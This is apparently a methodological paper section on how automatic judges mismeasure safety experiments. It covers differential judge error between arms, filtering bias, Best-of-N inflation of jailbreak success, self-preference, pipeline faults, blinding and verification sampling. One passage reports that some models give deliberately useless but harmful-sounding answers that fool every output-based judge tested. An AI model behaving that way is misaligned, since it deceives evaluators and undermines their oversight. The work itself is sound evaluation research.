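Suppose a judge catches 98% of flagrantly unsafe replies and 60% of borderline ones, whichever arm they come from. Its sensitivity in each arm then depends on the mix of the two. If 80% of the unsafe replies in the baseline arm are flagrant, sensitivity is 0.98 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.904. If only 30% are flagrant in the treatment arm, it is 0.98 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.714. The error is differential by the definition used here, even though the judge catches each kind of reply at the same rate in both arms.

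Flegal, Keyl and Nieto described the principle in 1991 in *Differential Misclassification Arising from Nondifferential Errors in Exposure Measurement*. They considered a continuous exposure, such as a dose, that researchers measure with the same random error in everyone and then split into "exposed" and "unexposed". People close to the cut-off are the easiest to misclassify, so a group with a larger share of its people there has a higher misclassification rate, even though the measurement is equally accurate for both groups.

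How much this matters for a safety experiment depends on whether the treatment produced the 30/70 mix by removing the flagrant replies or by softening them.

| Per 1,000 replies | Baseline | Treatment removes flagrant replies | Treatment softens them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagrant | 280 | 30 | 105 |
| Borderline | 70 | 70 | 245 |
| True rate | 35% | 10% | 35% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.904 | 0.714 | 0.714 |
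| Judged rate (specificity 0.95) | 34.9% | 11.6% | 28.2% |
| True effect (points) | – | −25.0 | 0 |
| Measured effect (points) | – | −23.3 | −6.7 |

In the removal case, the large drop in sensitivity distorts the measured effect only slightly. The treatment replaced 250 flagrant replies with safe ones. The judge flagged 245 of the originals and wrongly flagged about 12 of the replacements, so the measured drop is about 233. The 70 borderline replies appear in both arms, and the judge misses the same number in each, so they don't change the difference.

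In the softening case, the treatment turns 175 flagrant replies into borderline ones, which the judge misses much more often. The unsafe rate therefore appears to fall by 6.7 points under the judge's labels, while the reference labels show no reduction. Softer replies may be a real improvement, but the judge's sensitivity to borderline cases is an arbitrary way to measure it. A team that cares about severity would do better to rate it directly on a scale.

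The safe replies in one arm can also be harder to judge than those in the other. A flat refusal is easy to recognise as safe, but an answer that covers only the harmless part of a dangerous question is harder. Suppose the judge's specificity is 0.99 on flat refusals and 0.85 on these partial answers. If the treatment raises the share of partial answers among safe replies from 10% to 60%, overall specificity falls from 0.976 to 0.906. When 10% of the treatment replies are unsafe, this drop adds 6.3 points to the treatment's measured unsafe rate, so a method that makes the model less evasive looks less safe.

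This is also a reason not to apply a judge's published error rates to a new experiment. A sensitivity of 0.90 in a validation study is an average over that study's mix of easy and hard cases. Another experiment will have a different mix, and the mix will often differ between its arms.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested judges on 596 human-labelled replies from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. A classifier trained for the task had a sensitivity of 0.974 and a precision of 0.835, so it missed few harmful replies, but about one in six of the replies it flagged was not harmful. Three general chat models acting as judges had sensitivities between 0.06 and 0.65. A judge that misses this many harmful replies could have quite different sensitivities in the two arms if the arms contain different mixes of harmful replies.

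### When the judge has already chosen the outputs

Some safety treatments include a judge that checks each draft reply, and the user sees only the replies that pass. If the team then measures safety with the same judge, the treatment arm's result is determined in advance, because every reply being scored has already passed.

If a judge with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.95 filters 1,000 drafts, of which 300 are unsafe, it passes 30 unsafe drafts and 665 safe ones. Of the 695 remaining replies, 4.3% are unsafe. When the same judge scores these replies again, it flags 0% as unsafe because it has already passed all of them. It would flag 30.5% of the unfiltered drafts. The measured effect is therefore −30.5 percentage points, while the true effect is −25.7 points.

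The filter in this example works well, and the bias of 4.8 points is modest next to the true effect. The larger problem is that the judge's sensitivity in the treatment arm is now zero, because the only unsafe replies left are the ones it misses. It reports 0% whether 4.3% or 0.1% of the replies are unsafe. It would still report 0% if the filter's real sensitivity were 0.50, which would leave about 18% of the passed replies unsafe.

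The calculation assumes that the judge gives the same answer twice, but Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that some judges changed up to 5.7% of their verdicts on a repeat run with randomness switched off. A second pass would therefore flag a few replies, mostly close calls rather than the cases the judge reliably gets wrong.

Weaker selection has the same effect to a lesser degree. A team may train a model with the judge's verdict as the reward, or choose the best of 20 training checkpoints by judged rate. Both methods favour safe replies, but also unsafe replies that the judge misses.

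Attack studies have the opposite problem. Many of them count an attack as successful if the judge flags at least one of several replies to the same request. Suppose that every reply is harmless and the judge wrongly flags 5% of them. With one reply per request, the judged success rate is 5%. With 50 replies and independent errors, it is

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92.$$

Suppose a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies, its errors are independent, and a request counts as a success if any of its replies is flagged. If the baseline condition gets one reply per request and the attack gets 50, an attack that never produces anything harmful appears to raise the success rate from 5% to 92%. Even with a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack's apparent success rate would be 39%. Independence is a pessimistic assumption. Replies to the same request resemble one another, so a judge that is right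 about the first is more likely to be right about the rest, and the true inflation will be smaller. Giving both conditions 50 replies would remove the difference in this example, but with both rates at 92%, the comparison could no longer detect much.

### An audit across attacks and models

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges stay reliable when the attack, the model under attack or the topic changes. Theirs is the largest check of this kind among the studies discussed here. They sent 100 harmful requests from HarmBench to four open-weight models (Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen-3-32B) under five conditions: direct prompting, GCG, GCG-REINFORCE, PAIR and Best-of-N.

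The conditions differ in how much they involve a judge. GCG-REINFORCE uses a judge's verdicts while it searches for an effective prompt. Best-of-N draws many replies, up to 10,000 per request in this study, and picks those a judge rates as harmful. Both can therefore select for the judge's false positives as well as for harmful replies.

Human raters scored 6,642 replies from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and Schwinn and colleagues counted scores of 3 or more as harmful. They labelled 2,370 replies themselves and paid outside raters for the other 4,272. They reviewed 90 of the outside ratings and agreed with 95% of them on whether the reply was harmful.

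They then compared four judges (Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3) with the human labels on a subset of 2,746 replies. The subset had equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies for every combination of model and attack, so guessing would be right half the time. On average the judges did only slightly better than that. On replies to direct prompting, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy ranged from 45% for Llama-3.1-8B to 58% for the larger Gemma.

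In a balanced set, accuracy equals $(J+1)/2$, so those two accuracies correspond to Youden's $J$ of −0.10 and 0.16. Under the same condition, the same judge's verdicts carried a little information about one model's replies and none about the other's. This gap is only suggestive by itself, because the balanced set has about 137 replies per combination, which gives the difference a standard error of roughly 6 points, and because the example comes from a large grid of results. Across the full grid, however, no attack was consistently hard to judge for all models, so a correction worked out on one model may not suit another.

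A different cut-off would not have made the judges accurate. JailJudge gives a score, and how well a score separates two groups is usually measured by the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. On Llama-3.1-8B's replies, JailJudge's area ranged from 0.48 under GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 under GCG.

Adding more judges didn't help much either, because they tended to fail on the same replies. One judge was right 59% of the time overall, but only 30% of the time when the other three were all wrong. If their errors had been independent, the second figure would have stayed near 59%. In the filtering example above, scoring the filtered replies with a second judge is an improvement, but that judge will probably miss many of the replies the first one missed.

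Schwinn and colleagues corrected each attack's success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision for that attack. In the case they highlight, Best-of-N had the highest raw success rate and the lowest corrected one, so a study that relied on the judge would have reported the least effective attack as the most effective. The cause is the same as with the 50 harmless replies. When truly harmful replies are rare and the number of draws is large, false positives make up much of what the judge flags.

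Schwinn and colleagues had human raters label only the replies that another judge, a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT, had flagged. They did this to limit costs, because the great majority of attempts end in an obvious refusal, but it removes the easy cases. Imagine 1,000 replies, of which 900 are plain refusals, 50 are harmful, and 50 are harmless but look suspicious. StrongREJECT flags the last two groups. A second judge that gets every refusal right and guesses on the other 100 replies is 95% accurate overall but 50% accurate on the labelled set. So "near chance" describes how judges perform on replies that another judge has already flagged. It does not contradict the much better figures that Gao reports for a trained classifier on HarmBench's validation data.

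The selection also excludes harmful replies that StrongREJECT failed to flag. The study can show how many of StrongREJECT's flags were wrong, but not how many harmful replies StrongREJECT missed or whether it missed more under one attack than another.

The overall share of wrong flags is unclear. The paper reports 1,437 harmful replies (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%), but these percentages are swapped relative to the counts. The counts are probably right, because the paper also notes that the number of replies falls as the harm score rises. If so, nearly four in five of StrongREJECT's flags were false.

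Multiplying the judged rate $q$ by the judge's precision removes false positives but doesn't correct for harmful replies that the judge missed. The result is the share of replies that are both flagged and truly unsafe, which equals $Se \times p$, the judge's sensitivity times the true rate. Suppose that two attacks both succeed 40% of the time, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.90 for one and 0.60 for the other. Their "corrected" rates are 36% and 24%, a 12-point difference even though the true rates are equal. The reversal for Best-of-N could therefore be partly due to harmful replies that the judge missed. We can't tell from the data, because nobody labelled those replies.

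The correction can also be too large. It suits a study that stops at the first flagged reply, since precision is the chance that a flagged reply is truly harmful. If an attack collects ten flagged replies to the same request, the chance that at least one is harmful is higher than the precision. Schwinn and colleagues rely on this when they recommend collecting several flagged replies per request before declaring a success.

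Two more things limit what the audit implies for a comparison between a treated model and its baseline. First, it did not test any defences; its four models differ only in size and family. Schwinn and colleagues expect some defences to make judging harder, such as those that train a model to answer unsafe requests with garbled text, but they did not measure this. Second, the human raters scored whether the model complied, not whether the content would work. This matters because *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) found that some models answer harmful requests with text that sounds harmful but is deliberately useless, and that this text fooled every output-based judge tested.

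The audit is still good evidence that a judge's errors vary with the condition, sometimes by enough to reorder a ranking. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that noise at each stage of a safety evaluation, including the judging, can make it impossible to compare attacks and defences fairly, and the audit supports that argument. The audit does not give error rates that another team could use in its own experiment.

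### Self-preference

If a language model judges its own replies more leniently than other models' replies, it will favour whichever arm resembles it more. In many safety experiments this bias should cancel, because both arms come from the same original model. It will not cancel if the treatment trains the model on text the judge wrote, or if the arms are different models. For example, suppose a judge's sensitivity is 0.90 on ordinary replies and 0.80 on replies in its own style, and the treatment teaches the model that style. If the true rate in the treatment arm is 20%, the lower sensitivity would shift the measured effect by −2 points.

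A judge that ranks its own answers first may be lenient toward them, or they may be the best answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) addresses this problem by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight models answered medical questions, and each then ranked all eight answers. Judges ranked their own answers an average of 1.22 places higher than the rest of the panel did (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). Every judge did this, including those whose answers the panel ranked lowest. Neither the order of presentation nor explicit knowledge of who wrote each answer explained the difference.

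A judge's preference for its own outputs may extend to those of related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that can read images and found some self-preference in all of them. Among the judges built on Qwen models, 9 of the 12 scores for one model's preference for another's output were positive. If each score were a coin toss, nine or more would be positive about 7% of the time, so this is only weak evidence for a family effect.

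*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model that gets a hard question wrong is also likely to misjudge the answers to it, so a vote for its own wrong answer may be error rather than favouritism. The paper proposes testing whether the judge prefers its own wrong answer more often than it prefers an equally wrong answer from a model of similar ability. Studies without this comparison will tend to overstate self-preference, most of all on hard questions.

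The other objection, from *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), is that studies of generated text can't separate self-preference from style and quality. The paper therefore had judges score selections instead. When the judges didn't know whose selection they were scoring, self-preference disappeared, and a small effect in the opposite direction remained after controls. Telling the judges that a selection was their own raised its score, whether or not it was.

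These results may be compatible. A selection carries little of its author's writing style, while a medical answer of several paragraphs carries a lot. If judges favour text that reads like their own, the preference would appear in the medical study but not in the other one. Attempts to find the feature responsible have only partly succeeded. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) studied judges that check a reply against a list of criteria. It tested whether self-preference arises because judges favour text they find predictable (text with low perplexity), by comparing a judge's own outputs with others that were similarly predictable to it. The ratio it used would be 1 without self-preference. For the most predictable texts, the ratio was still 1.48 on a coding benchmark, but it was 1.03 on a health benchmark, which is close to no preference. Self-preference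 also grew with the length of the reply on both benchmarks, possibly because longer replies are harder to check.

These studies measured quality rankings and scores, not how often a judge flags unsafe replies, so applying their results to sensitivity and specificity is an extrapolation. Using a judge from a different model family than either arm is an easy precaution, and it matters most when the treatment involved training on a judge's own text. The studies don't establish self-preference as the main source of differential error in a typical safety experiment, and the evidence for style effects is more direct.

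### Differences in the pipeline

Sometimes neither the judge nor the treatment causes the difference in error. Ballı (2026) describes such a case from his own work in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, where he tested whether language models could tell a factual answer from a made-up one in Turkish and in English. One of the judges, GLM, chose correctly 96% of the time in English and 64% in Turkish.

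The 32-point gap passed every check he tried:

- It had appeared in a first run with 50 items, and it held up with 500, where the 95% interval for the Turkish accuracy was 60% to 68%.
- It had a plausible explanation, namely that GLM's training data contained little Turkish.
- It responded to a controlled experiment. The made-up Turkish answers came from DeepSeek, and when Ballı had Gemini write them instead, GLM's accuracy rose from 61% to 100%. This looked like an interaction between the judge and the model that wrote the answers.

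Ballı then read some of the answers. DeepSeek's were only a few words long. 81% were the start of a polite opening phrase, cut off, and another 12% were exact copies of the factual answer, so the question had no right answer. His code had applied the same limit of five tokens (word fragments) to judging and writing, which was enough for a judge to answer "A" or "B" but not for a model to write a paragraph. Calls to Gemini ran through separate code without that limit. After he fixed this, GLM's accuracy on DeepSeek's answers was 100%, and no difference between languages or writers remained.

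The controlled experiment failed to expose the fault because swapping the writer also swapped the code path, which tied the fault to the condition. In a safety experiment, the treated model often runs through different code too, since the treatment may add a system prompt, a filter or a reasoning step. Repeating the comparison with more prompts then gives a more precise estimate that still includes the error from the fault.

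Ballı's error also distorted a second result, though this one was partly real. Judges did have preferences about Markdown formatting, but the strength of the preference depended on the length of the answer, and so did its direction when DeepSeek was the judge, so the truncated answers gave a misleading picture. This is another reason to be careful with style effects from another study, where the replies may be much shorter or longer.

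A length limit can apply to the model's output or to the judge's input. In Ballı's case it cut off the model's output. If that happens in a safety experiment, the harmful text never exists and the judge is right to pass the reply, although the result is weak evidence of how the model behaves without the limit. A limit on the judge's input can hide harmful text that the model did write. Suppose a treated model writes long warnings before it complies, and in half of its unsafe replies the harmful part begins after the judge's input ends. If the judge passes those replies but catches 90% of the other unsafe ones, its sensitivity in the treated arm falls to 0.45. With a true rate of 30% in both arms, the measured effect is −13.5 points. The human raters would expose the problem only if they saw the full replies. If they read the same truncated text as the judge, they would pass those replies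 too, and the judge would appear accurate.

Fallback judges can create a similar difference. Some pipelines send a reply to a second judge when the first one refuses to score it, times out or returns something the code can't read. Suppose the first judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and the second 0.60, and 5% of the unsafe baseline replies and 35% of the unsafe treatment replies go to the second. Overall sensitivity is then 0.885 in the baseline arm and 0.795 in the treatment arm. At a true rate of 30%, this shifts the measured effect by −2.7 points, even if each judge is equally accurate on both arms. Code that counts every unreadable verdict as "safe" is equivalent to a fallback judge with a sensitivity of zero.

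The judge can also change between arms. Providers sometimes update the model behind a name, so a team that scored its baseline months ago and scores the treatment today may be using two different judges under one name. Ballı checked the two names he used for his answer-writing models and found that the model behind each had stayed the same during the study. Scoring both arms again in a single run, in mixed order, avoids this problem.

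Most of these faults are easy to see in the raw data but barely show in the totals. Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 raw outputs from each condition before computing any statistics, and reporting their average length. If 30% of the outputs are faulty, reading 13 gives a 99% chance of seeing at least one faulty output. If 10% are faulty, the same chance requires reading 44, so a short reading will catch a broken pipeline but can miss a fault that affects only a few replies. For a safety experiment, the text to read is the exact input the judge received, alongside the full reply and a record of which judge scored it.

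## Hiding the condition from judges and human raters

The text that a judge receives sometimes reveals the condition, for example through the treated model's system prompt or a file name. An assessor who knows the condition may judge the same reply differently because they expect or hope for a certain result. Clinical researchers call this observer bias. According to *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions*, it can be unconscious and often favours the experimental treatment. Blinding means hiding the condition from whoever assesses the outcome. In the causal diagram, blinding removes the part of the arrow from $A$ to $U$ that runs through the assessor's knowledge of the condition, but not the part that runs through the reply's wording.

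### Evidence from clinical trials

In a much-cited trial of plasma exchange for multiple sclerosis, only the neurologists who knew which patients had received the treatment found a significant effect. That result varied between time points and might be atypical, so Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues searched for every trial in which both blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same outcome (*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, 2012). They analysed 21 such trials with 4,391 patients. Most of the outcomes required judgement, such as whether a wound had healed.

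For each trial they calculated the odds ratio for treatment failure twice, once from each set of assessors, and divided the unblinded figure by the blinded one. A ratio below 1 means that the unblinded assessors made the treatment look better. The pooled ratio was 0.64 (95% interval 0.43 to 0.96), so knowing the condition exaggerated the odds ratio by 36% on average. The failure counts show where the difference came from:

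| | Treatment group | Control group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failures found by blinded assessors | 649 | 686 |
| Failures found by unblinded assessors | 421 | 563 |
| Shortfall | 35% | 18% |

The unblinded assessors were too optimistic about both groups, but more so about the treated patients. If the groups were the same size, the blinded counts would mean 5% fewer failures with treatment, and the unblinded counts would mean 25% fewer. These totals mix very different trials, so they are only a rough guide. If judges made the same kind of error when counting unsafe replies, a safety method would look better than it is.

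A few errors were enough to produce this bias. In the typical trial, changing the verdict on 3% of the patients would have removed the difference between the two sets of assessors. The size of the bias varied between trials, with ratios from 0.02 to 14.4. In one trial, which compared a new oral drug with the intravenous version, the bias probably favoured the control. Hróbjartsson and colleagues therefore advise against using 36% as a correction factor.

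The other large studies compare different trials with each other. *Empirical evidence of bias in treatment effect estimates in controlled trials* (Wood, Egger and colleagues, 2008) combined three collections of meta-analyses. Its analysis of blinding covered 746 trials, 432 of them blinded. The ratio was 0.75 (0.61 to 0.93) for subjective outcomes and 1.01 (0.92 to 1.10) for objective ones, such as deaths or laboratory results. Observer bias would produce this pattern. But many trials counted as blinded only because they were described as "double blind", so the study can't separate the effect of what the assessors knew from the effect of what the patients and doctors knew.

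*Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), a study known as MetaBLIND, made that separation. Its analysis of assessors of subjective outcomes covered 397 trials in 46 meta-analyses, and about half of the trials had blinded assessors. The ratio was 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18), which showed no sign of bias on average. The ratio also did not fall as outcomes became more subjective. It was 0.94 for the least subjective outcomes and 1.10 for the most subjective. The result surprised the team, which included Hróbjartsson.

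Differences in study design may explain why these findings conflict. When blinded and unblinded assessors judge the same patients, little besides blinding differs between the two results, whereas trials that blind their assessors may differ in many other ways from trials that don't. Moustgaard and colleagues suggest that looser, more pragmatic trials might both skip blinding and find smaller effects, which would hide the bias. Some assessors in "blinded" trials may also have worked out which treatment patients received, and the team may have misclassified some trials, which would generally push the result towards no difference. But the team expected confounding by other design flaws to exaggerate the effect of blinding rather than cancel it, and adjusting for several such flaws changed little.

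The results also conflict less than they seem to, since a ratio of about 0.9 lies inside the intervals from both the 21 trials and MetaBLIND. And an average near 1 could hide biases that favour the treatment in some trials and the control in others. *Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews* reports that a lack of blinding can bias trials with subjective outcomes, but that the direction and size of the bias are unpredictable. MetaBLIND had too little data to show whether unblinded trials varied more.

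Within-trial comparisons are probably the better guide for a safety experiment, since a team can also have the same outputs judged with the condition shown and with it hidden. Moustgaard and colleagues count 51 trials across three reviews of such comparisons, and all three reviews found a clear effect. The average size of the bias is unsettled, but hiding the condition label from an automatic judge takes almost no effort.

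### Do language-model judges react to a label?

The clinical evidence concerns people, whose hopes and careers may influence their ratings. A language model has neither, but a condition name in its input can still change its verdict. The closest evidence among the studies discussed here is about authorship labels, and it is mixed. Labels changed the scores in the experiment by Chae, Kim and colleagues, but did not explain self-preference in the study of medical answers. Neither study told a judge that a reply came from a treated or an untreated model, so the effect of such a label on a safety judge remains unknown.

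A team can measure how much knowing the condition biases its own judge by having the judge score every reply twice, once with a note that the reply comes from a safety-trained model and once with a note that it comes from the original model, regardless of its real source. The text is identical, so any difference beyond the judge's ordinary run-to-run variation comes from the note. If the judge flags 24% of replies with the first note and 27% with the second, unblinded scoring would shift the measured effect by roughly −3 percentage points.

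### From the clinical checklist to a judge's input

Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, recommends a tool called RoB 2 for assessing the risk of bias in a trial's result. *Aula 3 Ferramenta RoB 2.0* (2022), a set of course materials, reproduces the tool's questions, including "Could measurement or ascertainment of the outcome have differed between intervention groups?" The question of whether the assessors knew the treatment comes up only if the earlier answers have revealed no problem with the measurement itself, because a blinded assessor can still measure two groups differently.

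*Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients on the drug have more brain scans, so doctors find more symptomless tumours among them, even though the drug causes none. Extra visits to a clinic can have the same effect. Something similar happens in a safety experiment if the treated model asks more clarifying questions, because its conversations are longer and the judge has more turns in which to find something unsafe.

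Knowledge of the condition matters less for some outcomes. Higgins and colleagues consider it unlikely to affect a record of deaths or an automated test, but if the outcome requires judgement and the assessor knew the treatment, they call for a rating of at least "some concerns". Whether an agent deleted a file is closer to an automated test, because a script can check it, while deciding whether a reply is harmful requires judgement.

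For an experiment with an automatic judge, the question about measurement and the question about blinding lead to a short procedure:

1. Give every output a random identifier, and keep the file that links identifiers to arms away from the scoring code and the raters until the labels are final.
2. Remove system prompts, condition names and markers that only one method produces, such as a tag added by a filter. In an attack study, show the judge the plain harmful request in both arms, not the jailbreak text around it. If only one arm produces visible reasoning, decide in advance whether the judge should see it. Removing it hides the arm, but also hides anything unsafe in the reasoning.
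3. Use one judge version, one judge prompt, one decoding setting (such as the temperature, which controls randomness) and one truncation rule. Set the length limit above the longest output in either arm, because a shared limit still cuts more from the arm with longer replies.
4. Shuffle the arms together and score each output in a separate call, so that earlier replies can't influence later verdicts.
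5. Give human raters the same blinded material in the same mixed order, without the judge's verdicts.

Shuffling matters for human raters as well as for software judges. Suppose raters label all the baseline replies in the morning, when they catch 90% of the unsafe ones, and all the treatment replies in the afternoon, when they catch 80%. If 30% of the replies in each arm are actually unsafe, tiredness alone produces an apparent effect of −3 points. If the replies were shuffled, raters would on average catch the same share of unsafe replies in both arms.

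Blinding the raters is at least as important as blinding the judge, because their labels count as the truth. If raters know which arm each output came from and share the judge's leniency towards the treated model, an audit will show no differential error in the judge. Blinding all the scoring is also better than blinding a small sample to check the rest. Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against relying on a small blinded sample in clinical trials because such comparisons have too little statistical power.

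### When the outputs reveal their arm

Hiding labels doesn't blind raters if the outcome shows which treatment was used. Hróbjartsson and colleagues had to exclude trials in which, for example, X-rays showed the ceramic material that surgeons had used in the treatment group. After a few replies, a rater can just as easily recognise a model trained to open with an apology.

Recognising the condition affects people and automatic judges differently. A researcher who recognises the team's own method may be lenient towards it. An outside rater who notices two styles but doesn't know which is the treatment has less reason to favour either. A judge that reads one reply at a time, with no mention of an experiment, can't compare the conditions, but an apology in the reply can still change its verdict in a way that blinding can't prevent.

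To check whether the condition is hidden, the team can ask raters to guess which arm each output came from after they finish the safety labels. Asking earlier would draw their attention to the arms. Alternatively, the team can train a classifier to predict the arm from the text and test it on prompts it has not seen. With 100 outputs from each arm, random guessing has an accuracy between 43% and 57% about 95% of the time, so 65% accuracy would be good evidence that the arms are distinguishable.

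Success above chance doesn't necessarily mean that blinding has failed. If the treatment works, safety itself is a clue. Someone who guesses "baseline" for every unsafe output and "treatment" for every safe one will be right with probability

$$\frac{1 + p_0 - p_1}{2}.$$

If the two arms are the same size and have true unsafe rates of 30% and 20%, a rater can guess the arm correctly 55% of the time just from whether each reply is safe. With rates of 60% and 5%, this rises to 77.5%, even if nothing else about the replies differs. The team should therefore test whether raters can guess the arm separately for outputs with safe and unsafe reference labels. If raters beat chance within either group, the text differs between arms in some way that the label doesn't capture, such as style or severity.

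Even then, the difference may be harmless. A classifier could reach 95% from a habit of punctuation that the judge ignores. The guess rate does set a limit on differential error, however. Take equal numbers of unsafe outputs from each arm, and let $s$ be the success rate of the best possible guesser. The judge's verdict is itself a clue to the arm, and a guesser who used only that clue would be right with probability $(1 + |Se_1 - Se_0|)/2$. The best guesser must do at least as well, so

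$$|Se_1 - Se_0| \le 2s - 1.$$

Judge A has sensitivities of 0.90 and 0.65, so its verdicts alone would let someone guess the condition correctly 62.5% of the time. If the best possible rate were 55%, the two sensitivities could differ by at most 10 percentage points. The same limit applies to specificity among the safe outputs.

In practice nobody knows the best possible rate, and a real classifier or rater only gives a lower bound on it. A rate near 50% suggests that the raters' expectations didn't bias their ratings, because people who can't tell the arms apart can hardly favour one. It is much weaker evidence about the judge, which may react to a feature the raters overlooked. A high rate is a reason to check the judge's errors in each arm, but it doesn't show whether those errors differ.

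### Rewriting outputs into a common style

If style reveals the arm or misleads the judge, a team can have another language model rewrite every output in the same plain style before scoring. The rewriting experiment by Eiras, Zemour and colleagues suggests that this is feasible but that the choice of style matters. The HarmBench classifier's Youden's $J$ was 0.66 on the original replies, about 0.70 on bullet-list rewrites and 0.50 on story rewrites. If every reply in both arms had the same style and the error rates were otherwise equal, a true effect of −10 points would appear as −7 with lists and −5 with stories.

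Rewriting responses is unsuitable when the behaviour under study is partly stylistic. A neutral paraphrase can remove the flattery from a sycophantic answer, the pressure from a manipulative one or the insult from a hostile one. It can also turn garbled text into clear instructions that the model never gave.

The rewriting model makes mistakes too. It may refuse to reproduce harmful text, or leave out the dangerous detail while keeping the warnings around it. Suppose it does this to 10% of the unsafe baseline replies and to 30% of the unsafe treatment replies, whose harmful parts lie deeper in long disclaimers. If 30% of replies in each arm are truly unsafe and the judge makes no errors of its own, the judged rates would be 27% and 21%, so the rewriting would have created an effect of −6 points. Researchers can look for such errors by having blinded raters label a sample of originals and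 rewrites from each arm, without showing them which rewrite came from which original.

It is therefore better to score rewritten outputs in addition to the originals than instead of them. If both versions give similar effects, surface style probably contributes little, although both could share another error. If the effects differ, the team needs reference labels for the originals to tell which is closer to the truth. Simple rules, such as stripping Markdown symbols from both arms, remove less of the style, but anyone can check exactly what they changed.

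## Testing whether error rates differ between arms

To test for differential error, a team compares the judge's labels with reference labels in each arm. It draws prompts at random from the experiment, takes both arms' outputs for each prompt, and shuffles the outputs together. Raters then assign the reference labels without seeing the arm or the judge's verdict. Finally, the team tabulates each arm's outputs in a two-by-two table of judge label against reference label.

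Researchers can use the counts to test whether the judge's sensitivity or specificity differs between the arms, estimate how far its errors shift the measured effect, and check whether that shift is small enough to ignore. The first result does not determine the other two, because a large gap in sensitivity barely shifts the effect when unsafe outputs are rare, and equal error rates can still shrink it.

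### Which outputs to label

Using the same prompts in both arms prevents a difference between prompts from being mistaken for a difference between arms. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) gives an example from a study of demographic bias in model decisions about hiring, lending and triage. The wording of the instructions seemed to change how race affected the ratings. When the analysis compared wordings on shared applications, the change was −0.01 rating points, with an interval from −0.07 to +0.06. The apparent change had come from differences in the mix of applications between wordings.

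Raters who see the judge's verdict may defer to it or look for reasons to disagree. *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (2026), an audit of questions about Mexican regulation, acknowledges this problem in its own design. Its adjudicating agents read files that contained the models' answers and the judge's verdicts, so an agent could know that a model had failed before deciding whether the evidence supported the official answer. The paper recommends repeating the audit blind, which nobody had done.

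Labeling only the outputs the judge flagged requires fewer labels, but it measures the judge's precision and not its sensitivity, because the unsafe outputs the judge missed are all among those it passed. In the earlier experiment, 30% of replies are unsafe in both arms, specificity is 0.95, and sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.70 in the treatment arm. The judge flags 245 treatment replies, of which 210 are unsafe. Labeling those 245 replies would not reveal whether the 210 are all the unsafe replies in the arm or only half of them.

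Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, treat the same problem in medical records, where an algorithm searches for patients with a rare outcome and doctors check its results by hand. Their design reviews every patient the algorithm flags and a random sample of those it passes. Each reviewed patient in the second group then counts for several unreviewed ones. If the judge passes $N_-$ outputs and raters label $m$ of them, each labelled output has a weight of $w = N_-/m$. With $a$ unsafe outputs among the flagged ones and $c$ among the labelled passes, the estimated sensitivity is

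$$\widehat{Se} = \frac{a}{a + wc}.$$

The table applies this design to the experiment, with raters labelling every flagged reply and a fifth of the rest.

| | Baseline | Treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged replies, all labelled | 305 | 245 |
| Unsafe among them | 270 | 210 |
| Passed replies labelled | 139 of 695 | 151 of 755 |
| Unsafe among them | 6 | 18 |
| Sensitivity without weights | 0.98 | 0.92 |
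| Sensitivity with weights | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Specificity without weights | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Specificity with weights | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Without weights, a 20-point gap in sensitivity looks like 6 points, because flagged replies make up most of the labelled sample. If raters also label only a sample of the flagged replies, the labelled ones need a weight too, equal to the number flagged divided by the number of those labelled. The tutorial *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) describes an older correction by Begg and Greenes, which reaches the same estimates through Bayes' theorem. It also describes an extension for samples whose selection also depended on other recorded features.

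Labelling every flag is efficient when flags are rare, but here they are common. The design uses about 420 labels per arm to estimate $b_1 - b_0$ with a 95% margin of 4.1 points, while a simple random sample of 420 prompts would have a margin of about 3.1 points.

A judge's sensitivity is hard to estimate under any design when unsafe behaviour is rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 outputs are unsafe, and the judge flags 18 of them along with 49 safe ones. The two misses are among the 933 passed outputs. If raters label 200 of those at random, there is a 62% chance that they find neither miss and estimate the sensitivity at 1.00. If they find one, the estimate is 0.79. Tang and colleagues suggest labelling a pilot sample to learn whether misses cluster among passed outputs with higher risk scores, then labelling more of those outputs if they do. In their simulations, this narrowed the intervals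 when the misses were concentrated, but helped little when the score predicted misses poorly.

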